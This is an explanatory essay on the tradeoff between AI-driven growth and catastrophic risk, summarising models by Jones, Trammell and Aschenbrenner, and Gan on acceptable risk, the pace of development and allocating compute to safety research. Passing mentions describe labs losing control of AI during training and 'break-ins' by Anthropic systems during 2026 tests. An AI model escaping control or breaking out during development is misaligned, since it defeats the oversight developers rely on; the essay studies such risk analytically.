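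If companies are trying to protect a lead, we would expect them to favour rules that are easy for them to meet but expensive for newcomers. We would also expect them to resist limits on using their best models internally, because that use helps them stay ahead. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period counts against this explanation because it restricts exactly that use, though two weeks may matter little to a company that finishes new models only a few times a year. OpenAI's allocation data are less reassuring because they show most of the restricted computing power going to other models, although the company said it was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first.

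Anthropic's actions in January will test its motives. If it publishes its conditions beforehand, fails to meet some of them and extends the delay while its rivals keep releasing models, publicity and advantage will become much weaker explanations for the delay. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will need to see the test results to know whether six weeks was enough.

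## Economic models of growth, speed and catastrophic risk

If every AI company delayed its next model, none would fall behind the others, but society would still wait longer for any improvements better AI would bring to people's incomes and health. In return, society might have a better chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Economic models of this tradeoff can't predict how dangerous AI will be, but they help show which assumptions make growth and survival conflict.

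### How much danger is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones considers an AI that makes the economy grow much faster but might kill everyone. In his simplest model, using the AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT) and gives humanity a survival chance of e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. All the growth and danger come at once, so society only has to choose T.

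One more year of use adds a fraction g to everyone's consumption, but with probability δ it ends every life. Society should therefore continue until

v(c*) = g/δ

where c* is the level of consumption at which it should stop, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. An AI that adds 10 percent a year to consumption is then worth using only if the yearly risk is below 10/6 percent, or about 1.7 percent.

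As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and an extra dollar does less for them. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. When γ is 2, no amount of consumption can raise wellbeing above a fixed limit.

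Suppose growth is 10 percent a year and the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year, so society should stop when v reaches 10. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. When γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. Reaching that level takes 40 years and involves a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, or about 1.6.

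| γ | Consumption multiplied by | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start for any value of γ in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the model.

People who agree on how dangerous the AI is could still disagree about whether to use it if their consumption differs. When γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent. Someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8 percent.

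### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's other model treats the danger as a single gamble society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows, in percent, the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
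| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 | 95.1 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 | 26.9 |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies taking only a small risk, because wellbeing is already fairly close to its ceiling. That ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives, which add years rather than consumption within each year.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the jump. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1 percent. A constant yearly benefit is therefore worth 50 times its annual value (1/0.02). Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the multiple to about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so society could accept a 25 percent risk of extinction before counting any gain in consumption.

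Caring more about the future can make society accept less risk or much more, depending on whether people live longer. When γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same. If the death rate halves, lowering the discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because society gives great weight to the many extra years that future people would live.

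This method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which could justify lower limits. He leaves out the option of making the AI safer before using it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post, considers pauses, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing was best in some cases.

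In both models, Jones assumes that safety and growth conflict, since society can't have the AI's growth without its danger. The models calculate only how much danger is worth accepting for that growth.

### Can faster growth make survival more likely?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that safety and growth usually only appear to conflict. They start with state risk, which is danger that lasts as long as society stays at a given level of technology. The ability to engineer pathogens, for example, is dangerous every year until somebody develops good defences.

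Suppose society has to pass through a stage in which the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.2 percent before it reaches safer technology. The total risk is about 18 percent if the stage lasts 100 years and about 10 percent if it lasts 50. Stopping partway and staying there would be worst, because even a small constant yearly risk eventually makes a catastrophe certain.

To explain why the future might be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can give up consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk is

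δ = δ̄A^α x^β

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy, and δ̄ is a constant. Let α be 1 and β be 2. Doubling technology then doubles the risk if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the risk to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety keeps its old consumption and halves its risk.

In this model, a poor society spends nothing on safety, so risk rises with technology. As people get richer, they care less about extra consumption and have a more valuable future to protect, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. The risk falls fast enough to give society a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1.

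Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through an example in which γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 percent a year and today's risk is about 0.1 percent a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and society has a 65 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, the yearly risk would rise immediately to about 0.12 percent. But society would skip ten years of danger, and its chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

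When γ is high, extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, so they are more willing to trade it for safety. In Jones's model, society can make that trade only by using less AI, so a high γ leads it to give up the AI early. A high γ instead helps society survive continued growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because people there can spend money on safety.

### What the argument assumes

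The Kuznets curve requires richer societies to spend more on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this pattern in standard economic models and describes it as consistent with the data. But a commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that countries, however rich, may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. A race between AI developers could have a similar effect.

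Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that the government chooses the best balance between consumption and safety. They acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, and cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy on these risks is far from optimal. The expectation of a safer future depends largely on good policy, although passing through dangerous stages more quickly is beneficial even without it.

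Safety spending must also be able to keep up with new dangers, which means β must be greater than α. Otherwise, society could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero. In an early draft, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the economy and further research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

A further assumption is that all technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how faster growth can be harmful if it doesn't. In their example, dangerous technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while protection improves on a fixed schedule and reduces the risk in proportion to 1/(1 + t)². Society has about a 14 percent chance of lasting survival if k is 0.5, but no chance if k is 1.5. Faster AI development could be harmful in the same way if it brought more capable systems sooner without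 speeding up the work on controlling them.

The argument also counts risk over the whole future. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why the draft's graphs covered hundreds of years, when discussions of AI risk usually look 20 to 100 years ahead. The length of the period can reverse the result. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, a ten-year jump skips ten years at today's risk. But it also brings into the next 50 years ten later years that would otherwise have fallen outside that period, each with a risk of about 0.15 percent. Their equations imply that the jump raises the chance of a catastrophe in the next 50 years by a few tenths of a percentage point. It lowers the chance only over periods longer than about a century.

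*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises another objection, that speeding up may be a mistake if the peak in risk is very high or still far away. A high peak alone doesn't make speeding up a mistake, because a society that must cross it anyway does better to cross it quickly. The objection is stronger if waiting would lower the peak, for example because safety research takes time that money can't replace, or if today's risk is so low that society could wait for centuries with little danger.

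### When the danger comes from advancing

Some dangers may come from developing a technology rather than from having it. For example, a laboratory might lose control of a new AI while training it, even if the finished system would have been harmless. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and it is the most serious problem for the case for faster development.

Suppose the yearly transition risk is proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the pace halves the time spent at each level of technology but multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ, so the total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, each advance carries the same danger however quickly it comes, so speed doesn't change the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Jones's model makes this assumption. When ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total risk, as might happen if developers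 had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

If all the danger comes from developing new technologies, stopping completely is the safest choice, but slowing down may be no safer than continuing at the same pace. If ζ is 1 and society will develop the same technologies anyway, slowing down postpones the danger without reducing it.

Good policy can make faster growth safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once a society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration reduces total risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for the β and γ in their example. The result relies on one precaution protecting against several dangers. Testing wastewater for new diseases can do this, but laboratory safety equipment can't, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates how often precautions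 can be shared.

Real technology probably carries both state risk and transition risk. In this invented example, state risk is 0.4 percent a year. At today's pace, transition risk is 0.1 percent a year and the next stretch of technology would take ten years. Transition risk rises with the square of the pace.

| Pace | Years needed | Yearly risk | Total risk (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
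| Half of today's | 20 | 0.425% | 8.5% |
| Today's | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Twice today's | 5 | 0.8% | 4% |
| Four times today's | 2.5 | 2% | 5% |
| Eight times today's | 1.25 | 6.8% | 8.5% |

Society is safest when it grows at twice today's pace. Growth and safety conflict only above that pace, where extra speed adds danger. Below it, society can grow faster and become safer at the same time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may easily be high. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper by the business newsletter 2PM, concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That advice is sound only when growth is below the safest rate. 2PM also quotes the paper's statement that faster growth increases transition risk when yearly risk rises more than in proportion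 to the growth rate. Nobody knows whether AI development is now above or below the safest rate.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

A developer might be able to reduce the danger without changing its pace. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that initially gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate programming and ends when it outperforms the best human experts.

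During this period, people could permanently lose control of AI. At full speed, half of the danger is state risk, and the other half comes from steps up in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger, so knowledge gained early is more valuable.

The developer can take extra computing power for safety from its customers, who then get less service. New capabilities still arrive on time, so safety conflicts with growth but not with capability. If the developer instead takes the computing power from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but also prolongs state risk. With Gan's assumed numbers, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the added state risk, and each unit of computing power taken from research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

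Slowing research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and may be able to use them for customers. How much customers lose from the second delay depends on how many of those chips can serve them. Gan compares the two sources by the reduction in danger (total hazard) per unit of service that customers lose, which is the inverse of a shadow price of safety in lost services.

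| Source of extra safety compute | Reduction in danger per unit of lost service |
| --- | --- |
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if all the freed chips can serve customers | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if none of them can | 0.111 |

If customers could use more than 63.5 percent of the developer's computing power after the takeoff period, diverting compute from customers to safety sacrifices less than diverting it from capability research. Below that threshold, the reverse is true.

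Other assumptions can change the threshold a lot. It is 63.5 percent when the regulator lets customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the regulator allows a loss of 34.5 percent, the threshold rises above 100 percent. Taking computing power from research then does less harm than taking it from customers, however much customers could use, because they have so little left that losing more would hurt them badly.

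Research is also always cheaper if it starts with more than 64 percent of the computing power, and published estimates for real developers fall on both sides of that figure. How quickly the value of additional service to customers diminishes matters even more. The threshold can rise to 240 percent if that value diminishes faster, or fall to 43 percent if it diminishes more slowly.

Gan then calculates how much the two months of lost service could reduce the probability of catastrophe. If the developer raises the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 14.8 percent and keeps it there, the probability falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third and reduces the share over time, the probability falls to 51 percent. If the probability is initially 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. All the extra computing power is diverted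 from serving customers, so capability isn't delayed.

These falls follow from assumed parameters and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses 25 percent as a lower alternative. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent, or from 25 to 10. If a pause would help less than that, the fall to 51 percent is also doubtful. The main calculation also assumes that safety knowledge never becomes outdated and that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

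The model also assumes that the regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which may be hard in practice because some safety work makes AI systems more capable. If a regulator fixes the shares without knowing whether all the freed chips can serve customers, and they can, the probability of catastrophe could be as much as 5.9 percentage points higher than under a better-informed regulator.

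### Which assumptions researchers could measure

The case for a conflict between growth and survival is strongest if the danger comes from technological advances, if rapid advances are more dangerous than gradual ones, and if wealth doesn't lead to more safety. It is weakest if the danger already exists, progress brings ways to reduce it, and governments use them. Some of these assumptions can be measured.

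Economists already estimate γ from people's choices about work and spending, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate. But those choices involve ordinary changes in income, so they are weak evidence of how people would value the 55-fold increase in Jones's example.

Developers could study whether danger comes mainly from having models or from building them. They could count serious incidents per month of a model's use and per new model trained, and check whether incidents per new model rise when development speeds up. Anthropic's break-ins in 2026 happened during tests, so at least some harm occurs during development. But small incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, and a developer that looks harder will find more incidents.

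Developers could use their own records to check several of Gan's assumptions, such as how much computing power research uses and how much research slows when it gets less. They could also find out how many training chips are suitable for serving customers. The productivity of safety research is harder to measure, but a developer could give similar teams different amounts of computing power and compare their results.

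Researchers cannot measure the probability of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, and the figures they assume differ widely. Gan's 75 percent over 18 months amounts to an average yearly hazard about 900 times the 0.1 percent in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, although their example covers dangerous technology in general. But Gan's threshold stays at 63.5 percent whether the starting probability is 75, 25 or 5 percent. People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is could therefore agree on where to get the computing power for safety research, even if they disagree about how much to spend on it.
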